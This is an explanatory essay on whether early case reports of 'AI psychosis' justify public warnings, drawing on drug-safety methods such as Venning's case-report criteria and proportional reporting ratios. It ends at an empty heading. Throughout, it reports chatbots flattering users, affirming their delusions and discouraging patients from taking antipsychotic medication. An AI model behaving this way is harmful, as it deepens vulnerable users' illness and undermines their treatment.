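# When early reports of harm justify advising the public to change how it uses AI

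## Scattered reports, public warnings and the choice between them

An early health warning advises people to change their behaviour before anyone has established what is causing a harm. It usually starts from a few reports of people who fell ill and had something in common, when nobody has yet studied whether that common factor caused the illness or was a coincidence. Doctors and regulators have long faced this problem with medicines and infections. Since 2025 they have faced it with AI chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that reply in fluent everyday language and that many people use for company and advice as well as work.

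The suspected harm is psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to them. He had no verified cases and illustrated the idea with imagined ones. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a trickle of press reports becoming a flood in the summer of 2025. One widely read New York Times article, republished in Malaysia by The Star as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), concerned Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant. He had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice until, in May, he began discussing with it the idea that the world is a computer simulation. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Torres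 came to spend up to 16 hours a day in these conversations, and that the chatbot allegedly urged him to stop taking his medication and told him he could fly if he believed it completely.

A few clinicians also reported cases. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) mentioned in *Technological folie à deux* that two of them had seen similar dynamics in UK clinics, in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. In August Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), wrote on social media that he had seen a dozen people end up in hospital after losing touch with reality because of AI. Harrison Dupré brought the post to a wider audience in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*. "AI psychosis" became an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with chatbot use. Psychiatrists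 at UCSF who wrote up an early case prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because they do not know how the illness and the chatbot use are related, as one of them explains in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

If a journalist asked an expert in July 2025 whether people should cut back on chatbots, the expert could draw on some newspaper stories and some colleagues' recollections. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, was a plausible mechanism. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, but no study had compared how often psychosis appears in chatbot users and in similar non-users. Research on patients' records came later, including a Vanderbilt University study summarised in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, October 2026).

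### Reports, signals and denominators

Torres's story is an anecdotal report, meaning an account of one or a few cases of suspected harm with no comparison group. Sakata's account of his dozen patients is another. As a psychiatrist, Sakata could examine his patients, which a reporter cannot do, but he also had no matching group of people who had never used a chatbot.

The next step up is a signal, which is information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a product and a harm, and is strong enough to deserve investigation but not yet proof. For example, it would be a signal if psychiatrists in two countries independently described the same pattern of long, flattering chats followed by delusions.

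Turning a number of cases into a rate requires a measure of exposure, meaning how many people use the product and how much. The 700 million weekly users are a crude measure, since a person who asks for a recipe counts the same as one who chats through the night. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a raw count can mislead. Its example is a different harm, conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them. It estimates that such conversations among US users rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which users sought support over such thoughts rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from six in ten to one in three. These figures are rough, since they apply OpenAI's published numbers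 to every other company's chatbots, and the researchers' own model gives only 59% weight to the explanation that use rose while harm per use did not.

The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report. Dolan notes that monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as news coverage spiked and users were complaining that ChatGPT had become more sycophantic. Greater attention and a worse product would each have produced more reports, and both occurred at the same time.

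The last number is the background rate, which is how often the harm would occur among the same people without the product. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in every 100,000 people would have a first psychotic episode each year if chatbots didn't exist. Among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, that makes 140,000 episodes a year, and many of those people would be using ChatGPT as they fell ill even if it played no part in their illness. By November 2025, New York Times reporters had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises of various kinds during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Fifty is tiny next to 140,000, but reporters only find cases that somebody brings to them or that leave a public trace, so there could be thousands more. The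 count alone therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raises the rate of such crises.

### Four things one can do about a report

People who disagree about whether there is enough evidence often have different actions in mind. Someone who hears of a possible harm can respond in at least four ways.

1. Investigate. In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Østergaard's programme, which Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions* lays out, is more systematic: case reports by clinicians who have examined the patients, interviews with people who had delusions, and experiments on volunteers as they talk to a chatbot.
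2. Publish the fact that one is investigating. Østergaard (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, did this for his own field in an editorial that the journal accepted two days after receiving it. In August 2025 the company did something similar in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), admitting to instances, "while rare", in which its GPT-4o model had failed to recognise signs of delusion, and promising better tools to detect distress.
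3. Advise people to change what they do. In Østergaard's *Chatbots and delusions*, an editorial mainly about mania, he suggests that people who know they are vulnerable to psychotic or bipolar disorder, from their own illness or their family's, should be very careful with chatbots. He wants psychiatric services to tell patients and relatives so. The American Psychological Association has since issued an advisory of its own.
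4. Restrict the product. A company can withdraw a version, and a government can keep one off the market. The same editorial asks for laws under which chatbots would have to pass "psychological safety tests" before release.

The categories sometimes overlap. OpenAI's August post also introduced pop-up reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. These reminders are close to advice, but they don't hint at any risk.

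The four acts also can't be ranked by how much proof each needs, because the proof needed for a restriction depends on who imposes it and what it restricts. OpenAI restricted its own product in April 2025, before the stories became common, by withdrawing a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company withdrew the update because it was "overly flattering or agreeable". Nobody had to show that it had made anyone psychotic. A company can easily undo its own update on little evidence, but a legislature that bans a product overrides the choices of everyone who wanted it and should need much more evidence.

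Advising the public is different from investigating a possible harm or banning a product. Advice leaves the decision with users, who may ignore it, and whoever issued it can withdraw it. Advice given before anyone has established a causal link is called precautionary advice. Newspaper stories cannot justify banning chatbots, but whether they justify a sentence of caution to people with bipolar disorder is a separate question. Readers can also mistake news that psychiatrists are investigating for advice to stop using chatbots.

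### Two ways of being wrong

Precautionary advice is a false alarm if the product turns out not to cause the harm. For example, psychiatrists might tell people to avoid long chats, and later studies might show that oncoming psychosis keeps people up all night typing but that the typing has no effect on the psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, think it equally plausible that illness drives the heavy use, although in their account the chatbot then makes the illness worse.

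A missed alarm is a real harm about which no warning came, or none in time. Østergaard's example is social media, where he thinks both awareness of the damage to mental health and the political response came far too late. (The example works only if social media did the damage.)

| | Experts advise caution | Experts give no advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots cause the harm** | Correct warning. Users who were never at risk give up some comfort or convenience, and the company loses some use. | Missed alarm. The people who fall ill bear the cost, along with their families and the services that treat them. |
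| **Chatbots do not cause the harm** | False alarm. Users who gave up something helpful bear the cost. So do the company and the adviser, whom fewer people may believe next time. | Correct silence. Nobody loses by the lack of advice. |

Failing to warn the public of a real danger badly harms a few people, some of whom may die. A needless warning can also do a lot of harm, which is easy to overlook because most of it is spread thinly over a great many people. Dohnány and colleagues cite estimates that between 2% and 24% of people use chatbots for companionship, emotional support and personal advice. Applied to 700 million weekly users, that is between 14 million and 168 million people, many of them lonely or on a waiting list for therapy. Some users say that chatbots have made them happier or even reduced their suicidal thoughts, and for them, advice to stop is more than a small inconvenience.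 Much of the evidence for these benefits is self-reported, so anyone who discounts anecdotes of harm should discount it as well.

The table is also too simple because chatbots might worsen a psychosis that is already under way but never start one in a healthy person. If so, advice to the whole public would be a false alarm for nearly everyone and a correct warning for a small group, which is an argument for addressing that group instead.

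### Waiting is one of the options

An undecided expert who tells the journalist that more research is needed has, for the time being, chosen the right-hand column of the table, because users carry on as before. If the harm is real, some of them will fall ill in the meantime.

Waiting may still be the best choice if a good study is due next month and the harm is rare. But people can be harmed in the meantime, and one can give advice without being sure of the cause. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was personally "quite certain" of a causal relationship, that his opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested it, and that people prone to mental illness should meanwhile be very cautious. The warning threshold for a piece of advice is how probable the harm has to be before the advice does more good than harm. A short formula derives it from the losses in the table.

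Waiting to warn the public about AI can quickly expose many more people to harm. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly users when it withdrew the flattering update in spring 2025 and 800 million by the autumn. Many of these people use it for purposes that no regulator has approved. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 sought mental health advice from a chatbot in 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

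The product also changes while researchers are studying it. OpenAI released its flattering update on 25 April 2025 and decided two days later to return to the March version, which Altman soon described as sycophantic too. In August the company made GPT-5 the default, a model that flattered less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Some users complained that it was cold, and by mid-October Altman was announcing that ChatGPT could be a friend again. A psychiatrist who saw a patient in May and published the case in November would have been describing a chatbot that most users no longer used, though its behaviour might well return. Advice about a particular model can be out of date before most people hear it. But OpenAI can change the default for hundreds of millions of people in a weekend, which no drug company can do with pills already in people's homes, so a fix will sometimes arrive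 before a warning.

Outsiders cannot see the usage data. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the largest study of ChatGPT use, in which the company's own economists and a Harvard colleague analyzed 1.5 million conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. By October, OpenAI had announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that an updated model gave 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory replies to people in distress, according to the company's own measurements.

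Official reporting does little to fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union and California required companies to report AI incidents, with New York to follow in 2027. The California and New York laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. A family in Ohio whose son became delusional after weeks of chatting with an AI had no official AI register to report it to. The same researchers caution against reading sparse data as a sign that little harm is occurring.

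Chatbots are too new to have a long record of warnings that later proved right or wrong, but other fields have one. Drug-safety agencies practise pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harms after they go on sale. During outbreaks, health officials have had to tell people what to do before they knew how a disease spread or what damage it did. Researchers have also been able to check the effects of decades of health warnings, some of them correct, some mistaken and some late. Medicines are probably the closest match to chatbots, because they are already in wide use when reports of harm arrive, and the reports come in one patient at a time.

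## What a single case report can show

Doctors often learn of a new drug's dangers from a report about one patient or a handful. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced how 18 important drug reactions came to light and found that the first alerts were "almost always anecdotal reports". An agency that ignored such reports would have learned of most of those reactions later. But all 18 reactions were real, so they don't show how often such reports are false alarms. To find that out, researchers have to collect the reports first and then wait to see which are confirmed.

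### Forty-seven reports, 18 years later

Venning, a medical officer at the British health department, searched the 1963 volumes of four leading medical journals for papers that seemed to be the first to connect a particular drug with a particular harm (*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, 1982). Of the 52 papers Venning found, five were planned studies. The other 47 were anecdotal, and about half of those described a single patient.

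He began by asking which of the 47 a careful reader could have believed in 1963, without waiting for more evidence. Six features made a report convincing:

- Rechallenge. The patient recovers, meets the drug again by chance or on purpose, and the harm comes back. This settled five reports, including one about four people who became psychotic after using cyclopentolate, a drug in eye drops.
- A known mechanism. Phenoxypropazine, an antidepressant, seemed to have damaged two patients' livers, and five chemically related drugs had already done the same.
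- Immediate onset, as when a patient has a violent allergic reaction straight after taking the drug.
- A local reaction, such as skin that turns pale at the spot where a doctor applied a steroid.
- A new route for a known reaction. Doctors knew that steroids could bring on a diabetic state, and now saw it in patients who had only put them on their skin.
- Repetition of a very rare event. Five patients developed Fanconi syndrome, an unusual kidney disorder, and all five had taken tetracycline that had degraded. Few people have the syndrome and few take spoiled tetracycline, so coincidence was hard to believe.

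Venning also suggested looking at dose, since a harm that appears mainly in patients on the highest doses is unlikely to be a false alarm.

For the reports with none of the six features, he searched textbooks, two databases of medical papers and the department's own files to see whether anyone had since confirmed the reaction.

| How the report looked in 1963 | Reports | What Venning concluded 18 years later |
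|---|---|---|
| Immediate, local, or a known reaction by a new route | 14 | Correct |
| Rechallenge (5), known mechanism (8) or a repeated rare event (1) | 14 | Correct |
| None of these | 19 | 7 verified, 12 not |

Counting the 28 convincing reports and the seven that others later verified, 35 of the 47 (74%) were right. *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (Vandenbroucke, 2001) called this record "amazingly good". Venning preferred to look only at the 19 doubtful reports, of which 12 (63%) were still unverified and may have been false alarms. Both figures are correct, but the 74% applies to a report picked at random from the 47, most of which carried strong evidence. A reader can check a particular report for the six features, and if it has none of them, the record of the 19 doubtful reports is the better guide.

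The 74% is also partly due to Venning's method. He counted the 28 reports as correct because he found them convincing, and followed up only the ones he doubted. Nobody could have checked the phenoxypropazine report, because the drug had left the market. He proposed testing his criteria on the reports from 1964 to 1966, to see whether they predicted which reactions others would verify.

The 63% is closer to an upper limit. Eight of the 12 unverified reports concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and no further case had appeared in print. Some of these may have been real but extremely rare reactions. The other four concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill. Further anecdotes about the hair loss proved nothing, since many women lose hair without taking the pill. The sample is also small, and seven verified reports out of 19 are compatible with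 a true rate from about 16% to 62%.

One of the seven correct reports, published in 1963, described a heart attack in a woman taking an early contraceptive pill. Heart attacks are common, and the report met none of the criteria. It took seven years for a study to verify the link and 13 for doctors in general to accept it. Venning thought that unconvincing anecdotes "cannot represent a logical basis for any regulatory action", though he wanted someone to investigate the serious ones promptly. Regulators can take a drug off the market, and a report with perhaps a one-in-three chance of being right is a poor reason to do that, but it could still be enough to justify mild advice.

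### Most reports get no follow-up, and a few need none

Most case reports never get a proper test, however long one waits. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes an earlier review, led by Loke in 2006, of 63 published reports of suspected drug reactions. Nearly six years after publication, nobody had evaluated 52 of them in any detail, and controlled studies supported only three. The 2024 paper looked at 56 suspected reactions that researchers had found by statistical searches of large databases of reports, and it found no confirming study for any of them. For one, miscarriage after antiviral drugs, a later study had found no link between the drugs and bad birth outcomes.

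This makes Venning's 12 unverified reports harder to interpret, since a report could be unverified because it was a false alarm or because nobody studied a real harm. It also matters to anyone who proposes to wait for verification before advising the public, because verification requires somebody to do the study. The wait may be shorter for chatbots, which attract more research than an obscure drug reaction does.

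At the other extreme, Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of harm for which one well-documented case is enough to establish the cause. Doctors may find the drug in the damaged tissue, as with kidney stones that consist almost entirely of the drug triamterene. The injury may be exactly where the drug was, like a mouth ulcer where someone held an aspirin against the gum. A test may reproduce the harm, as when a doctor puts the drug on one patch of skin and an inactive substance on another, shines ultraviolet light on both, and only the first patch reacts. Or the microbe infecting a patient after a live vaccine may match the one in the vial.

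None of these proofs depends on timing, but they can still be wrong. For example, if a kidney stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there. Even a definitive case shows only that the harm can happen. Aronson and Hauben say that it would still take studies to find out how often it does.

A chatbot leaves no residue in the brain, and no test can tell a delusion it encouraged from one that would have arisen anyway. Reports of AI psychosis therefore have to rely on the weaker sort of evidence in Venning's list.

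### The UCSF case

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from UCSF, among the first that psychiatrists published from their own practice. They had the chat logs of the patient, Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional. She took an antidepressant, as well as the stimulant methylphenidate for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never been psychotic or manic.

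Ms. A started using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, when she had a "36-hour sleep deficit" from being on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but others were about whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him, and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

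Pierre and colleagues list several confounders, meaning other possible causes that were present at the same time as the suspected one: the stimulant, the lack of sleep, an existing mood disorder and what she called a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking". A stimulant and two nights without sleep can produce a psychosis without a chatbot. But most people who are short of sleep and take stimulants don't become psychotic, so something else may have triggered hers, and the chatbot is an obvious candidate.

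### Mechanism: what a transcript proves

For a drug, a known mechanism usually means that the drug's chemistry predicts the harm. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a transcript in which it affirms a user's delusion. Pierre and colleagues treat this as important evidence because a chatbot replies to the user, unlike the radio and television that people with psychosis have long had delusions about. They conclude from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped Ms. A's delusions to form.

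A transcript can look damning even when the chatbot was probably not the main cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had a long transcript of his chats with ChatGPT. It told him "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed" and agreed, in a manner of speaking, that he had created a parallel universe. But before the episode he had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and he then slept about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the likelier cause. Drugs complicate other reports too. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who used AI a great deal at work and had previously had psychosis from steroids and cannabis.

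Venning's 12 unverified reports from 1963 also include two with plausible mechanisms, one that the contraceptive pill caused hair loss and one that hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug, caused cancer. The pill does slightly alter the timing of hair growth, and hydralazine had caused benign tumours in animals. Sycophancy makes it believable that a chatbot could feed a delusion. That is some evidence that it does, but it is much weaker than the evidence from five closely related drugs that had all damaged livers.

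A transcript proves what the chatbot wrote. The man in Shah and Morrin's report refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, in the emergency department and cited advice from ChatGPT. The transcript confirms that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking it, though he might have refused anyway, as manic patients often do. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a chatbot agreed with a 19-year-old patient that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. One authentic log is enough to establish that a chatbot can discourage a psychotic patient from taking medication. A psychiatrist who reads it has good reason to start asking patients what their chatbots say about their medication, whatever caused the psychosis.

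### Dose, and illness that causes the use

The obvious measure of dose is hours of use, and published cases often involve many. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months and recalled talking to it for five hours at night.

A doctor normally sets the dose of a drug before the patient reacts to it, but chatbot users decide for themselves how much to use the chatbot. Oncoming illness can increase that use by keeping people awake or driving them away from friends and family. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation, because the supposed effect produces the supposed cause.

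Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's patient already believed that online media were sending him coded messages, and had been diagnosed with first-episode psychosis, before his chatbot use grew to several hours a day. The chatbot may well have made him worse, but it can't have started an illness he already had. The Vanderbilt study of patients' records, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), similarly classed 18 of its 28 cases as chatbots amplifying existing symptoms and only three as chatbots setting off new ones.

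To establish whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first, a report needs a dated chat log and someone other than the patient who remembers when the odd behaviour began. The girl's log started three months before she came to hospital, and her sleeplessness and confusion began a week before. That is some evidence that the chatbot contributed. But she had earlier symptoms of anxiety and depression, a family history of mood disorder, probably a virus, and a supply of energy drinks. About two months later she had a depressive episode and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. She may have become ill even without the chatbot.

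A few cases are harder to explain by other causes. Danish psychiatrists have described a student who used no drugs, had no personal or family history of mental illness and generally slept about eight hours a night, yet became manic and delusional during weeks of intense ChatGPT use. These details rule out most of the usual alternative explanations, but not stress or coincidence. He was under a lot of stress, and some people have a first manic episode in their twenties without using a chatbot.

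### Rechallenge: Ms. A's relapse

Rechallenge ought to help here, since it uses patients as their own comparison. If someone recovers, goes back to the chatbot and becomes psychotic again, the pattern resembles that of the eye-drop patients of 1963. Ms. A did go back to ChatGPT, and three months later her delusions returned. But almost all the other possible causes were present again too, so her relapse can't isolate the chatbot's effect.

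| | First episode | Treatment in hospital | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delusions** | Present | Cleared | Present |
| **Chatbot** | GPT-4o, which encouraged her | No use reported | GPT-5, with little encouragement |
| **Stimulant** | Taking it | Paused | Taking it again |
| **Antidepressant** | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
| **Antipsychotic** | None | Taking it | Stopped |
| **Sleep** | 36-hour deficit, then a sleepless night | Sedative at bedtime as needed | Little, because of air travel |

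The relapse fits the theory that chatbots cause psychosis, but it fits the stimulant and the lack of sleep equally well, and stopping an antipsychotic can bring on a relapse with no other trigger. The only clear change was in the chatbot, and it is evidence against the theory. Ms. A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They take this as support for the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. This isn't decisive either, because a belief that a chatbot introduced in the first episode might come back later without further encouragement.

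A clean rechallenge would change the patient's chatbot use while keeping sleep and medication constant. Aronson and Hauben add that a rechallenge is stronger evidence when patients don't know they are getting the drug again, or when they sometimes get a placebo instead. Patients would know they were using a chatbot, although they might not know which of two models was answering. It would also be hard to justify deliberately sending someone who has just recovered from psychosis back to a flattering chatbot. So most rechallenges that psychiatrists see will be accidental, like Ms. A's.

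Recovery after a patient stops using a chatbot is informative for the same reason and confounded in the same way. Shah and Morrin's patient got better on a ward where his care plan included "no ChatGPT", but he was also taking olanzapine, sleeping, and no longer taking mushrooms.

### The remaining criteria

Immediate onset, one sign that an exposure caused a harm, doesn't fit AI-related delusions well. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, which leaves time for many other causes to act. Ms. A's illness developed much faster, but she was awake for most of that time, so lack of sleep could also have contributed.

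Chatbot cases have no real equivalent of a local reaction. The closest may be a delusion about the chatbot itself, such as Ms. A's belief that ChatGPT was testing her, but its theme is weak evidence about the cause because delusions draw their themes from whatever technology is around.

The idea of a known reaction by a new route fits chatbots better. Psychiatrists have long known of *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusion, and a chatbot that agrees with everything might be a new way for something similar to happen. But the parallel is weaker than the one between a steroid cream and a steroid pill, which contain the same kind of substance. A chatbot is not a deluded relative, and in the published cases the delusion mostly starts with the user.

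Psychosis in chatbot users clearly fails the test of a repeated rare event. Repetition was convincing in Venning's example because both the kidney disorder and the spoiled drug were unusual. Psychosis is much less rare, so the background rate will produce many cases among chatbot users even if chatbots cause none.

By these standards, the published cases of AI psychosis resemble Venning's 19 doubtful reports more than his 28 convincing ones. The AI cases have a plausible mechanism and some suggestive timing, but so did several reports that nobody ever verified. Seven out of 19 is a reason to take such reports seriously without treating them as settled, but it is not the probability that chatbots cause psychosis, since it comes from drug reports that journal editors had selected.

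### A poisoning with a traceable cause

In another case the patient also became psychotic after consulting ChatGPT, but the evidence is quite different. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape.

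His blood test showed an unusually high level of chloride. Bromide in the blood can cause this reading on some laboratory equipment. Bromide was once a common ingredient of sedatives, and doctors in the early 20th century knew that too much of it caused psychosis. When the man improved, he explained that he had wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt for three months with sodium bromide he bought online. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital, came off his antipsychotic before he left, and was still well two weeks later.

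The cause of the psychosis in this case is about as certain as a cause can be in medicine, because the mechanism has been known for a century, a laboratory measured the dose, and the patient recovered as his blood chemistry returned to normal. This is the kind of physical proof Aronson and Hauben had in mind.

But only the link between bromide and psychosis is this certain. The link between ChatGPT and bromide rests on the man's own account, because his doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. The man may have seen a similar answer, perhaps in a passage about cleaning products, or he may have learned about bromide some other way. Ms. A's psychiatrists, by contrast, could read what the chatbot told her but could not establish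 that it made her ill.

The two cases also involve different harms. The man's chatbot seems to have given bad chemical advice to someone who was still sane. As far as anyone knows, it did not encourage a delusion, so his case should be counted as dangerous health information rather than AI psychosis. It is also much easier to base public advice on his case, even though one patient can't show how often chatbots suggest replacing table salt with sodium bromide. The poison is well understood and nobody loses anything by avoiding it, so anyone can tell the public not to make that swap, whatever a chatbot suggests.

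## When reports add up to a signal

Few reports are as clear as the one about bromide poisoning. Drug-safety agencies mostly receive weaker reports, and too many to read each as carefully as Venning did, so they have to look for patterns among them. The FDA received 780,000 reports in 2011 and more than 2.3 million in 2021, according to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*.

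Agencies look for a pattern called a signal. The official European definition, in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), requires only that a possible causal link be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". The definition also covers new aspects of a known link, such as a side effect that is more common or more severe than doctors thought.

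### From report to decision

Agencies differ in the details, but a report usually goes through six steps.

1. Intake. Patients, health professionals and manufacturers send in reports. They don't have to believe that the drug was responsible: *Safety of Janus kinase inhibitors in rheumatoid arthritis*, which draws on the FDA's database, notes that the agency accepts events "whether or not" anyone thinks the drug caused them. The same paper points out that the database lacks the length of treatment and the time between taking the drug and falling ill, which are two of the first things a reviewer would want to know.
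2. Case definition. Staff file each event under a standard term, so that two doctors' different descriptions of the same reaction end up in the same count. For a few harms, such as severe skin reactions, specialists have agreed on criteria that a case must meet.
3. Removal of duplicates. One patient can generate several reports as new details arrive. The usual remedy in US data, which *A Comprehensive Disproportionality Analysis of Drug‐Related Head Injury Reports* follows, is to keep only the latest version of each case number. That won't catch a patient whose doctor and daughter each reported the same event under separate numbers.
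4. Screening. A computer goes through the pairings of drug and harm and flags those with suspiciously many reports.
5. Clinical review. Reviewers read the flagged reports, looking for plausible timing, rechallenge, a relation to dose and the absence of other causes, much as Venning did. They also consider how many patients took the drug and whether its leaflet already mentions the harm. If the evidence justifies further analysis, the signal is "validated". In the European Union, an official then has 30 days to decide whether the EU's drug-safety committee should take it up, and a signal that passes this stage is "confirmed".
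6. Action. The committee assesses all the available evidence, including any studies, and recommends what to do. It might change the leaflet, restrict the drug or leave things as they are.

Outsiders may misread some of these terms. A "confirmed" signal is one that the committee should discuss, and the guideline states explicitly that confirmation does not imply a causal link. A signal is "refuted" if the committee could not establish a causal link at the time, which does not show that the drug is harmless. A newspaper could easily report a confirmed signal as a proven danger and a refuted one as evidence that the drug is safe.

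### The proportional reporting ratio

Screening usually relies on disproportionality, meaning that a harm makes up a larger share of reports about one product than of reports about others. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Evans, Waller and Davis developed it in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001), using reports to the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting suspected drug reactions.

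Suppose an agency has 1,000 reports about one drug, 20 of which mention a particular harm, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 500 of which mention the same harm.

| | Reports naming the harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This drug** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| **All other drugs** | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The harm's share of the reports is 20 / 1,000 = 0.02 for this drug and 500 / 100,000 = 0.005 for the others. The ratio is 0.02 / 0.005 = 4. If the share had been the same for this drug as for the others, five of its reports would have involved the harm instead of 20.

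Evans and colleagues flagged a pairing if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, and this became the customary rule. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected if the drug and the harm were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in 20. The example passes easily, with a value of about 43. But three reports out of 150 would also pass, with the same ratio of 4 and a chi-squared of about 7.

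A study in the European Medicines Agency's catalogue used another rule. It also requires three reports, but instead of the other two conditions, it requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data) to be above 1. With 20 reports out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, and with three out of 150, it runs from 1.3 to 12. Both pass, although the second is compatible with anything from a slight excess to a very large one.

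Passing either rule does not prove that the drug caused the harm. One reason is that an agency screens thousands of pairings, so some can pass by chance. Among 10,000 pairings in which the drug was harmless, roughly 200 would have a raised ratio and clear the chi-squared threshold by chance, though the other conditions would remove some of them.

Another reason is that people who take drugs are often already ill. *Unveiling the hidden risk of caspofungin* found a ratio of almost 21 for septic shock, from 81 reports. Caspofungin treats serious fungal infections, and serious infections can cause septic shock, so the ratio could be this high even if the drug never contributed. When Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 newly marketed drugs, it flagged 481 pairings. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, so the rule is evidently good at detecting real reactions. Another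 13% were probably due to the patient's illness, and 17% (about 80) needed further evaluation.

The ratio also depends on reports unrelated to the harm. If a television programme prompted another 1,000 people to report that the drug in the example made them feel sick, the harm's share of reports would drop from 20 in 1,000 to 20 in 2,000. The ratio would then fall from 4 to 2, though the drug would be just as dangerous. The calculation doesn't use the number of people who took the drug, so it can't give a risk per patient.

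Still, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites research showing that higher ratios tend to go with higher risks in epidemiological studies. It also describes the trade-off in setting the threshold. If it is too low, reviewers get so many flags that they have less time for the real ones, and if it is too high, they find real reactions late or never. A false alarm at this stage takes some staff time, and the public never hears of it. An agency can therefore tolerate far more false alarms in its screening than in its warnings, so meeting a screening threshold isn't enough by itself to justify a warning.

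### Missing reports and stimulated reports

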